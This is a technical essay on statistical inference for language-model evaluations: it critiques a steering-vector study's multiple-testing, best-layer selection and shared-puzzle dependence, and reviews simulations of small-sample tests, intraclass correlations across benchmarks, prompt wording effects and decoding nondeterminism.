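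A step-down version gains some power. If one or more settings are significant, the researcher removes their columns and repeats the procedure on the rest until no more settings are significant. Removing columns usually lowers the threshold. Romano and Wolf's version finds the thresholds by bootstrapping. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) describes it as less conservative than Bonferroni and Holm because it takes the dependence between tests into account.

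The max-statistic procedure can find many more significant results than Holm. On a dataset of 4,088 tests about riboflavin production, Hemerik found 74 with the max-statistic procedure and 53 with Holm. The familywise guarantee requires that reversing the signs of all of a naming's improvements together gives equally likely data in the settings where steering has no effect. So the earlier caveats about skewed effects and shared puzzles still apply.

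Nobody outside the team can run the procedure on the 14 namings without the full table, but we can estimate its likely result by assuming that every pair of settings has the same correlation. If that correlation were 0.5, the adjusted p-value for cross-naming steering at layer 40 would be about 0.11. At 0.8, it would be about 0.07, and it would fall below 0.05 only if the correlation exceeded roughly 0.9.

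### Picking the best layer

Choosing the layer after seeing the results also exaggerates the effect. Kharlapenko and colleagues, for example, list each naming's best gain over four layers, on the grounds that different namings respond best at different depths. For in-naming vectors, these best gains average 3.9 points, while the average gain across all four layers is only 0.8 points.

Even if the layers did not differ, picking the largest of four noisy numbers would produce most of that gap. The largest of four independent normal values is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above their mean. If the values have correlation ρ, the excess shrinks to 1.03√(1 − ρ) standard deviations, because the variation they share moves all four together. The table compares the published figures with those expected by chance, using the typical standard deviations of 3.9 points for in-naming vectors and 3.3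 for cross-naming vectors.

| Vectors | Average over four layers | Average best of four, published | Expected by chance, independent layers | Expected by chance, correlation 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-naming | 0.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Cross-naming | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The published averages lie between the two chance predictions. If the layers don't really differ, these averages imply a correlation of about 0.4 between layers. That is close to the 0.5 expected from the shared baseline and far from the 0.9 required for the layer 40 result. Some namings may still work better at particular layers, but these figures are not evidence of that.

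In the paper's opening figure, steering raises accuracy on the original Mystery vocabulary from 33% to as much as 43%. This ten-point gain matches the largest of the 56 in-naming gains (14 namings at four layers). If 56 gains were drawn from a single normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the observed gains, the largest would average about 9 points. A ten-point gain is therefore unsurprising as the best of 56, and a new run of the same naming at the same layer would probably give less.

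The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that steering works most clearly at layers 20 and 40. The four cross-naming means have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, which is less than the 0.6 or 0.7 or so that chance alone would produce. The best estimate for any one layer is therefore close to the overall average of 1.4 points, even for layer 20, where the mean was 1.8.

The more settings a study tries, the more the best result tends to exaggerate that setting's true effect. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 22 layers at five strengths each, for a total of 110 settings. If these were independent and equally good, the best would look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. To avoid this bias, they chose the setting on validation questions and reported accuracy on separate test questions.

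### Are refined vectors better than random ones?

A significant result for refined vectors at layer 20 and a non-significant one for random vectors don't show that the two differ. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* gives the example of p-values of 0.009 and 0.011, which fall on opposite sides of a 1% threshold but are almost the same evidence. This mistake is very common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* looked at studies whose design called for comparing a treatment's effects in males and females, and found that researchers tested the difference in only 29% of them. Otherwise, they most often just noted which sex had the significant result.

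The direct comparison requires the correlation between the refined and random improvements, which is not reported. The shared baseline suggests a correlation of about 1/2 and the best-of-four gains suggest about 0.4, which is enough for a usable estimate.

| Comparison at layer 20 | Difference (points) | t with correlation 0.4 | t with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-naming minus random | 1.93 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
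| Cross-naming minus random | 2.14 | 1.90 | 2.08 |

The two-tailed p-values would be between about 0.06 and 0.10, so refined vectors probably did better than random ones, but the evidence is moderate. It is at least as strong as the evidence from comparing refined vectors with no steering, and an unlucky unsteered run cannot affect it because both runs were steered. An unlucky baseline would also tend to make random vectors look helpful, but the model solved five fewer puzzles with them than without steering, which suggests that the baseline was not unlucky.

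This comparison covers only layer 20. The table of tests has no random vectors at layer 40, where the smallest p-value occurred. At that layer, the researchers make the same error by contrasting cross-naming vectors (p = 0.021) with in-naming vectors (p = 0.274). The two differ by 0.86 points, which would give a t of about 1.0 if their correlation were 1/2. The correlation would have to exceed 0.87 for a one-tailed test of the difference to reach significance.

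### One test on the average over layers

The corrections above test whether any single setting stands out. A defender of the study could object that this misses the main pattern, since refined vectors produced a positive average in all eight settings. If steering helps a little everywhere, looking for one outstanding setting is an inefficient way to detect the effect.

Fisher's method combines p-values by adding up their logarithms, and it assumes that the tests are independent. The eight tests here are positively dependent, and Hemerik warns that the method tends to give too many false positives in that case. The combined p-value it gives here, 0.003, may therefore be too small.

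A sounder approach is to average each naming's improvements over all eight settings and run one t-test on the 14 averages. A single test needs no correction for multiple testing. The shared baseline isn't a problem either, because each naming has its own unsteered run. Luck in those runs varies between namings, so the standard error includes it. The test still has the usual limits of a test on condition averages, including that it leaves out variation from the shared puzzles.

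The mean of the 14 averages must be 1.08 points. Its standard error depends on the correlations between settings, but it can't exceed 0.935, the average of the eight published standard errors, and it reaches that value only if all settings are perfectly correlated. So t must be at least 1.08/0.935 = 1.16. If the settings were uncorrelated, the standard error would be 0.34 and t would be 3.18. The table also shows this calculation for each kind of vector. The 5% cut-offs for t are 1.77 for a one-tailed test and 2.16 for a two-tailed test.

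| Correlation between settings | t, all eight settings | t, cross-naming at four layers | t, in-naming at four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.18 | 3.09 | 1.53 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 (lowest possible t) | 1.16 | 1.61 | 0.77 |

With a plausible correlation of 0.4 or 0.5, the test on all eight settings falls just short of one-tailed significance, with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.07. Averaging has a limited benefit because it reduces the chance variation specific to each setting but not the variation in the baseline. With a correlation of 0.5, using eight settings instead of one lowers the standard error by only a quarter.

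The cross-naming column is the study's strongest evidence. A t of 2.0 or 2.1 gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.03, nearly as low as the best single result, and it doesn't depend on picking a layer. The team had a reason in advance to expect more from cross-naming vectors, but they also expected in-naming vectors to work. Because they could have reported either average, they had two chances to find a significant result. Doubling the p-value to correct for this brings it close to 0.05 in a one-tailed test and 0.1 in a two-tailed one.

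The 112 separate improvements, one for each naming in each of the eight settings, would replace these ranges with exact values for the layer-averaged t, the correlations and the max-statistic p-values. Adding the 14 improvements from random vectors would settle the comparison at layer 20. Accounting for the shared puzzles as well would require the pass or fail result for every puzzle in every run, about 14,000 outcomes, which would fit in a small spreadsheet.

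## Simulation studies of small-sample tests and intervals

Cross-naming steering at layer 40 has a two-tailed p-value of 0.042, but nobody can check whether that result is a false positive without knowing the true effect. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true effect, generates thousands of datasets from it, and runs the test and computes the interval on each one. If the chosen effect is zero, the share of significant results is the false-positive rate. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the chosen effect.

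These shares are estimates too. A rate p measured on R datasets has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R). For a true rate of 5%, that is 1.3 percentage points with 300 datasets and 0.15 with 20,000, so small differences between methods in a small simulation may be due to chance.

### Pass-or-fail questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the usual error bars on benchmark scores, which are the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of pass-or-fail answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

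Most of the shortfall at 100 questions comes from datasets in which the model gets everything right or everything wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true value. If all true accuracies are equally likely, so are all scores from 0 to 100, and 2 in 101 datasets have one of these two extreme scores. They account for about 1.9 of the 2.5 percentage points of missing coverage. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, coverage with 100 questions is 94.3%.

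Bowyer and colleagues saw this collapse in practice on a maths competition with 15 problems, where some intervals had zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error separately for each candidate accuracy, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Both had close to 95% coverage at every sample size tested.

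The Bayesian interval succeeded partly because its prior was the same distribution that generated the true accuracies. Under that condition, a 95% Bayesian interval must contain the truth 95% of the time on average, however small the dataset. Simulations in which the prior is wrong are more informative. When the true accuracies clustered around 50% or near one end of the scale, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small datasets, but their coverage was generally at least as good as the usual interval's.

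Another of their simulations has questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller's clustered standard errors are meant for this case, but in small datasets neither they nor the simple standard errors gave correct coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping did. The test was severe, because two questions from the same group have an average correlation of about 0.6 under the distribution they used, compared with 0.1 for the same puzzle in two namings in the worked example. The Bayesian model again had an advantage, because it assumed the same distribution that the simulation used to set the strength of the grouping, even when the team fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%.

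### The wrong cut-off and the wrong divisor

None of these intervals for a single accuracy is a t interval. The table shows the effect of mistakenly using 1.96 instead of the t cut-off when the data are independent and exactly normal. The last column adds a second error, dividing by n instead of n − 1 when estimating the variance. The simplest bootstrap intervals contain both errors.

| Observations | t cut-off | 1.96 | 1.96, variance divided by n |
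|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 12% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 14 | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| 30 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| 100 | 5% | 5.3% | 5.4% |

*False-positive rate of a two-tailed 5% test on normal data*

Using 1.96 as the multiplier instead of the t distribution's value makes little difference with 100 observations, so the failure that Bowyer and colleagues found at that sample size comes from pass-or-fail scoring. The difference is larger with 14 observations, but the t distribution corrects for it exactly. Their results are a good reason not to use 1.96 with 14 condition averages, but they provide little evidence about the t-test.

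They did try a t-based interval in one setting, where two models answer separate sets of questions. Its coverage was better, but it was often more than 1 unit wide in the smallest datasets, and they dismissed it, arguing that the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true value. That is true for a single accuracy, but a difference between two accuracies can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so an interval must be 2 units wide to be certain of containing it. An interval of width 1 is still nearly useless, but three questions per model provide little information.

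### Paired scores

Arawjo's simulations are the closest to the steering study because they include differences between two sets of scores on the same items. They cover pass-or-fail results, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. The continuous scores follow 14 differently shaped distributions, some with most of their values at zero. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value. These are the results for paired continuous scores, the type most like condition averages.

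| 95% interval for the mean difference | Coverage, 15 items | Coverage, 100 items | Coverage, 15 real items | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| t after a log-odds transformation | 95.1% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 86.7% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 91.7% | 94.5% | 90.6% | 82.3% |
| Bootstrap of the t statistic | 94.2% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 85.3% |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 95.3% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 87.0% |

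The ordinary t interval does well for the difference between two sets of scores even with 15 items, and subtraction seems to be a large part of the reason. Scores piled up at one end of a scale are badly skewed, but subtracting one such set from another cancels much of the skewness. For a single average of continuous scores, the interval's coverage with 15 items was only 88%.

The percentile bootstrap is the simple bootstrap interval described earlier. For 15 normal observations, the two mistakes in the previous table would give it a coverage of about 92%, almost exactly what Arawjo found. Coverage was worse for paired pass-or-fail results, at 63% with 15 items and still only 89% with 100.

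The tests show a similar pattern. Arawjo measured false positives with 20 or more items, and power for true differences of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations.

| Test, paired continuous scores | False positives, 20 items | False positives, all sizes | Power, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 4.9% | 4.9% | 54% |
| Wilcoxon | 4.8% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Permutation | 5.0% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Sign test | 2.8% | 3.2% | 44% |
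| Percentile bootstrap | 7.0% | 6.6% | 58% |

The t-test's false-positive rate in its worst setting was 9.7%, but most of the excess over 5% is due to chance. Each of the roughly 490 settings had only 300 datasets, so even if the true rate were 5% in all of them, the highest measured rate would typically be about 9%. Chance can't explain the worst coverage in the previous table, 87%. That probably comes from settings with a real effect, where one set of scores is bunched against the end of the scale and the differences are skewed.

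Arawjo recommends Wilcoxon over the t-test for such scores because it is slightly more conservative in small samples, makes fewer assumptions and is familiar. The simulations give no reason to prefer either test, and they leave out skewed effects, where the choice matters most. To simulate no true effect, Arawjo draws both sets of scores from the same distribution or, for real data, randomly swaps the two scores on each item. Both methods make the differences symmetric around zero. When effects are skewed, as in the earlier example of many small gains and a few large losses, Wilcoxon gives far more false improvements than the t-test.

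### Why the two studies recommend different intervals

To compare two models on the same pass-or-fail questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo tested that interval and preferred an older formula by Bonett and Price, which adds a small correction to the counts. The two studies used similar data but judged the methods by different standards.

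Bowyer and colleagues averaged coverage over a spread of true accuracies. By that standard, both intervals are safe in Arawjo's simulations, with average coverage of 97% for the Bayesian interval and 98% for the Bonett–Price interval. Arawjo gave more weight to the worst setting, where coverage was 89% for the Bayesian interval and 92% for Bonett–Price. Some of Arawjo's settings are deliberately extreme, such as one where 0.1% of the questions are passed by only the first model and 38% by only the second. On samples from real benchmarks, the two methods performed almost identically, so someone comparing two ordinary models could use either.

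### Sample-size rules and the floor of 15

Arawjo built the results into *evalstats*, a program that chooses a method automatically, and attached three sample-size rules to them.

- Don't use bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.
- Use the Romano–Wolf correction for several tests only with 30 items or more. Below that, use Shaffer's procedure.
- Report no statistics at all with fewer than 15 items.

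The evidence supports the rule about bootstraps for percentile intervals, but not for all bootstrap methods. With continuous paired scores, bootstrapping the t statistic worked nearly as well as the t interval at 15 items. For pass-or-fail results, its coverage was only 59%, so the type of data matters as much as the number of items.

Romano–Wolf, the bootstrap version of the max-statistic procedure, was erratic in small samples. On real pass-or-fail results, its familywise error rate was 7.8% with 10 items and 2.5% with 30. On continuous scores it was too cautious, at 1.2% with 15 items. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm when a study compares every pair of conditions. When every test has the same baseline, as in the eight steering tests, it gives the same values as Holm.

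A permutation version of the max-statistic procedure, closely related to the sign-flip version described earlier, had an error rate of 4.9% on continuous scores with only 15 items. Arawjo advises against it because its error rate reached 6.9% in one group of pass-or-fail settings and because it runs slowly. The speed matters when simulating thousands of studies, but for a single study it took about half a second. It looks like the better choice for 14 condition averages.

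The steering study has 14 condition averages, one fewer than the program's minimum of 15. Arawjo says the program needed a cut-off somewhere and describes 15 as only "loosely informed" by the simulations. The choice of 15 also draws on research into a different problem, how many human ratings are needed to correct an AI grader's scores. The t-test works the same way with 14 averages as with 15. Adding one average lowers the critical value of t from 2.160 to 2.145 and, for the same standard deviation, makes the interval about 4% narrower. The study would have met the minimum if the team had kept the naming it excluded, but that exclusion was sensible and is a poor reason to withhold a p-value.

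Whether a study meets the minimum sample size also depends on what counts as an item. The program would accept the study's 100 puzzle averages in place of its 14 naming averages, so meeting the minimum doesn't show that the user chose the right unit.

### Simulations with few groups

Economists have studied the same problem with groups such as states or schools. They usually fit a regression to all the individual records and calculate cluster-robust standard errors, which allow any dependence within a group but rest on theory that assumes many groups. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, simulated data with as few as five groups and found that standard tests at the 5% level can give false positives about 10% of the time.

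The table of cut-offs and divisors explains much of this, since making both mistakes with ten groups gives a rate of 10% even with ideal data. Didenko and colleagues quote rates of 8% to 12% for 11 to 20 groups, a little higher than the table implies. Real groups differ in size and in other ways, which makes the standard error harder to estimate.

Cameron and colleagues brought the rate back to about 5% with bootstraps that resample whole groups and recalculate the t statistic each time. The best known is the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly chooses, for each group, whether to reverse the signs of all its regression errors. Arawjo's advice rests mainly on the failure of simpler bootstraps, so this result doesn't contradict it.

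Other methods correct the standard error directly. CR2 enlarges the regression residuals because a fitted model follows its own data too closely. CR3 leaves out one group at a time and measures how much the estimate changes.

For the steering study, all these methods lead back to tests already described. With K namings, equal numbers of puzzles and nothing to estimate except an average, the basic cluster-robust variance is

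Σ(dₖ − d̄)² / K²

where dₖ is the average improvement in naming k and d̄ is the mean of those averages. This is too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K. CR2 and CR3 both correct it to s²/K, which is the squared standard error in the ordinary t-test. The wild cluster bootstrap, if it assumes no effect when generating its data, reverses the sign of each naming's improvement and so becomes the sign-flip test. A researcher with a balanced design therefore gains nothing from the more elaborate software. It is useful when conditions have very different numbers of items, or when the analysis includes other variables.

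The wild cluster bootstrap can fail badly when only a few groups receive the treatment. The steering study avoids that problem because the team ran every naming both with and without steering.

Coverage also falls on real benchmark results when there are few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a large pool and checked whether an interval from bootstrapping whole problem templates contained the score on the full pool. Coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. The last figure is lower than the 90% implied by the table for ten observations because the ten templates came from three difficulty levels, with only three or four in each. On a set of coding tasks, coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, since resampling a single repository can't show how repositories differ. Qiu points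 out that CR2 and the wild bootstrap also depend on the groups present in the sample.

### False positives when the analysis ignores the items

The methods for grouped data described so far all assume that the groups are independent, but the namings share puzzles. Psychologists have simulated this problem with people in place of namings, and pictures or words in place of puzzles.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny, in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), criticise experiments that show participants photographs of Black and White people and then analyse only each participant's average. Clark described the same mistake in studies that used words. In simulations of such analyses, the false-positive rate often exceeds 50% under realistic conditions. *Power and Type-1 Error Trade-Off in ANOVA versus Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, a thesis that based its simulations on a real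 dataset of 1,590 records, found rates of up to 58% when the analysis averaged over the stimuli. The rates for mixed models with the right random effects stayed close to 5%.

These rates are far higher than the 19% for a two-tailed test in the steering example. In a large sample, a rate of 58% means that the true standard error is about 3.5 times the reported one, compared with 1.55 times in the steering example. The gap is mainly due to the design. When one set of photographs shows Black people and another shows White people, any difference between the sets in how people respond to the individual photographs becomes part of the measured effect. The steering team removed much of this kind of variation by comparing each puzzle with its own baseline.

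The number of participants also matters, because hundreds of them shrink the reported standard error much more than 14 namings can. In the worked example, differences between puzzles would have to make up about 42% of the variance, instead of 10%, for the two-tailed t-test on the 14 namings to give false positives half the time.

### From simulated studies to a real one

A simulated error rate depends on the situations the researcher chose to simulate. Bowyer and colleagues found 92.5% coverage when they assumed that a model is as likely to have 1% accuracy as 50%. The usual interval would have done better for a group of models that all score between 40% and 60%. Arawjo's overall rates are averages over a list of distributions, and a different list would give different averages. Results from the simulated settings that most resemble a particular experiment are more informative about it than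 the average.

The one-tailed t-test in the steering study could have a false-positive rate of 5%, as it would if steering had no systematic effect on any puzzle, or 14%, as in the worked example. Simulation can't determine which rate applies, because more simulations would only measure the two rates more precisely. To find out, the team would have to check whether the same puzzles improve consistently across namings.

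## How strongly real evaluation results depend on shared sources

The worked example used an invented intraclass correlation of 10% for scores on the same puzzle. In several real evaluations, researchers have measured intraclass correlations ranging from almost zero to about 75%.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the variance between groups as a share of the total:

ρ = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

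If a model always gets either every question about a passage right or every one wrong, ρ is 1. If its results on one passage's questions agree no more than its results on questions about different passages, ρ is 0. For groups of m items each, ρ determines the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. In the worked example, each puzzle appears in 14 namings, so the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3. The 1,400 scores contain about as much information as 610 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.85 points to 1.28. A small ρ can still matter if the groups are large. With ρ at 0.04 and 100 items per group, the design effect is almost 5.

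### Templates, repositories and passages

One of the highest measured values comes from GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school maths problems. Its 250 templates, based on 100 original questions, span three levels of difficulty, and each template produces many variants with different details. Qiu had a small maths model attempt each problem 64 times, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates, with 16 attempts per problem.

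| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of 95% intervals that assume independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row because the calculation assumes independence and so leaves out the templates. With 10 templates, two equally good models could easily differ by 10 points if each were tested on its own set of problems.

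Here ρ is about 0.74, so ten variants of each template have a design effect of 7.7, and 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, but it grew by a factor of 3.5. The difference arises because drawing 100 different templates, as in the first row of the table, uses a large share of the pool (including 30 of the 40 hardest in one version of the experiment). Two such draws overlap heavily, so their scores vary less than the formula assumes. After correcting for this overlap, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49 from 15 of the original questions and measured 3.52 on the other 85. Both figures are medians over 20 random splits, and predictions from single splits were off by up to 16%.

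ρ also depends on how many attempts go into each score. Averaging 16 attempts removes most of the luck in single answers, which makes the scores for variants of one template more similar. The reported figures imply that ρ would be lower with one attempt per problem, but still at least about 0.34. When Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of the 16 attempts succeeded, the estimate fell to 0.28 and became very imprecise, ranging from 0 to 0.61 across splits.

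Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from separate data, brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for average accuracy. For the any-of-16 score with 10 templates, coverage reached only 76%. Qiu's first version of this test made the any-of-16 correction look slightly better because it split the templates within each difficulty level, which allowed the same original questions to appear in both halves of the data.

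SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, is at the other extreme, with a typical ρ of about 0.04 for tasks from the same repository across 129 AI systems with public results. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole set raises the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0, so the 40 tasks give about as much precision as 26 random ones. Much of this correlation arises because some repositories have harder tasks, and adjusting for difficulty lowers ρ to 0.012. ρ also varies between systems, from under 0.01 to over 0.07. A value of ρ therefore applies to a particular model on a particular benchmark, and the GSM-Symbolic value comes from only one model.

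The best-known evidence on passages and translations is Miller's comparison of standard errors with and without grouping. The largest ratio between the two, about three on the reading test DROP, is often quoted, but the other ratios were smaller. Converting each ratio to an approximate ρ puts these results on the same scale as Qiu's.

| Evaluation | Shared source | Items per source | ρ | Design effect | Standard error grows by a factor of |
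|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates | Template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| DROP | Passage | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| MGSM | Maths problem, translated | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2 repositories | Repository | 20 | 0.04 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

DROP and RACE-H both contain several questions about each passage, but accounting for this grouping triples the standard error on DROP and raises it by only a tenth on RACE-H. Knowing that items share a source is therefore not enough to predict how much the standard error will change.

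A large ρ doesn't prove that items share a source, because the formula works for any grouping that explains variance, whatever the reason. Qiu sorted the 500 problems of MATH-500, which have no known common origins, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each draw took all its problems from 12 of these groups, the formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.1, and it grew by a factor of 2.9. It grew because some draws contained more hard problems than others. With the mix of subjects and difficulties held constant, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage.

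### When more tasks don't help

Evaluation results can share more than tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts by AI agents at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The agents combined 54 models with 13 scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. The researchers used a Bayesian mixed model to divide the variance in success, measured in log-odds, as follows.

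| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 29.9% |
| Task within a benchmark | 29.7% |
| Residual | 16.8% |
| Task × scaffold | 5.5% |
| Task × model | 4.0% |
| Scaffold | 4.0% |
| Model | 3.2% |
| Other combinations of benchmark, model and scaffold | 7.0% |

Two attempts at the same task by different models with different scaffolds share 60% of their variance, while two attempts by the same model on different benchmarks with different scaffolds share only 3%. The second figure is low partly because most models in the sample were recent and fairly close in ability. Differences between models would account for more of the variance in a sample that included much weaker models.

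The team then calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks models. Reliability here is the share of the variance in models' average scores that would persist with new tasks and new scaffolds:

σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_task×model/n + σ²_model×scaffold/a + σ²_res/(na))

where n is the number of tasks and a the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but leaves the third unchanged. If one model happens to work well with a particular scaffold, it keeps that advantage on every task. Even with infinitely many tasks, reliability would rise by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would go from 0.148 to 0.153.

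Hardy and colleagues suggest spreading the same total number of tasks over more benchmarks. They project that this would raise reliability from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. The existing benchmarks already have reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 for choosing a complete system (a model with its scaffold), because the person choosing also wants to know how well the model and scaffold work together.

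The exact limits on reliability are less certain than the principle, because each benchmark has results from only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate the model × scaffold variance well. For example, the team's measure of how well scaffolds agree on the ranking of models is 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58.

### Prompt wording

Prompt wording is a more common condition than the steering study's vocabularies, and its effect can be very large or very small. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each.

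| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model × prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

The prompts' 36% share of the variance in originality can't be attributed to trivial rewording alone. Some prompts differed only in phrasing or spelling errors, but others told the model to be a highly creative person or to avoid generic ideas, which ought to change originality. The paper criticizes other studies for treating a sample as fixed, but all 12,000 of its own runs were about the same object, and the results could be different for a brick or a paperclip.

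The GPT-4 counting study by Ball and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, is a better test of changes that shouldn't matter. The two phrasings described earlier gave accuracies of 48% and 76% on lists of 20 words. With the first phrasing, accuracy fell to 30% when the model counted "airedale" among "aspidistra" instead of mangoes among peaches, and to 31% when mangoes made up about 70% of the list instead of half.

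If these four versions were a random sample of ways to pose the task, ρ would be about 0.18. That is moderate, but with 500 runs per version the design effect is about 90, so the 2,000 answers are worth about 22 independent ones. The usual formula would give a margin of error of about 2 points for the overall accuracy, but the standard error alone should be about 11 points.

The effect of a change also depended on the length of the list, so testing only one length could have misled a researcher about another. Making mangoes more common lowered accuracy from 89% to 70% on lists of 10, but raised it from 12% to 19% on lists of 30.

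### Repeated runs with identical settings

As the steering team noted, greedy decoding doesn't make a model's answers fully repeatable. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the answer.

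*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a change. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The team ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a competition with 30 problems, but only 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed almost all of the variation.

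The standard deviation of 9.15 points is probably too high to be typical. If results on different problems vary independently, the standard deviation on 30 problems can't exceed 9.13 points, and it reaches that only if the model has a 50% chance of solving every problem. The other reasoning model had a standard deviation of 4.6 points on AIME'24, and the two models without reasoning training had standard deviations below 2 points.

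The MATH500 results are more useful for judging the steering study. The two reasoning models' scores had standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.6 points, which would correspond to 2.3 and 3.6 points on 100 problems. The difference between two runs of that size would have standard deviations of 3.3 and 5.0 points. The 14 steering improvements had standard deviations of 2.3 to 4.8 points, depending on the layer and vector, so rerunning the model without steering might have produced much of the spread between namings. The comparison is rough because QwQ-32B is a different model and results may vary less on a single fixed computer setup than across 12 different ones.

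Other reports confirm that greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable, but they don't measure how much the variation affects accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the answer to one prompt changed from the 58th token onwards in a batch of 8, but not in batches of 32 or 128. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared pairs of runs by three models on identical prompts for tasks with tools. Out of 60 pairs per model, 46, 32 and 31 had the same number of steps and tokens in both runs. The two runs in each of the other pairs must have differed somewhere, but many may still have reached the same result.

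Variation between runs is sometimes small. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested the model Phi-4 with five random seeds at each of several temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks words), and the standard deviation between seeds was always below 1.5 points. Temperature mattered much more. Accuracy fell from 36% with greedy decoding to 14% at the highest temperature, a drop that averaging over seeds at one temperature would not have revealed.

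### From scores to improvements

Nearly all of these measurements are of scores, but a test of an intervention uses the difference between two scores on the same item. For example, the ρ of 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic can't be applied to the steering study because it mainly reflects differences in difficulty, which cancel when the baseline is subtracted. The steering study requires an estimate of how consistently an intervention helps on the same puzzle across conditions.

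The closest evidence comes from comparisons between models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports a correlation, r, of 0.3 to 0.7 between two leading models' scores on the same questions. If both scores have the same variance, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance of a single score, or between 0.6 and 1.4 times.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the variance of differences directly for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks it was close to p(1 − p), the variance of one pass-or-fail score for a model with accuracy p. For 100 puzzles, this rule gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points at 5% accuracy and 5.0 points at 48%, the lowest and highest baseline naming rates mentioned earlier for the steering tests. The observed standard deviations, from 2.3 to 4.8 points, are about what one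 would expect from comparing two different models of similar ability on such puzzles.

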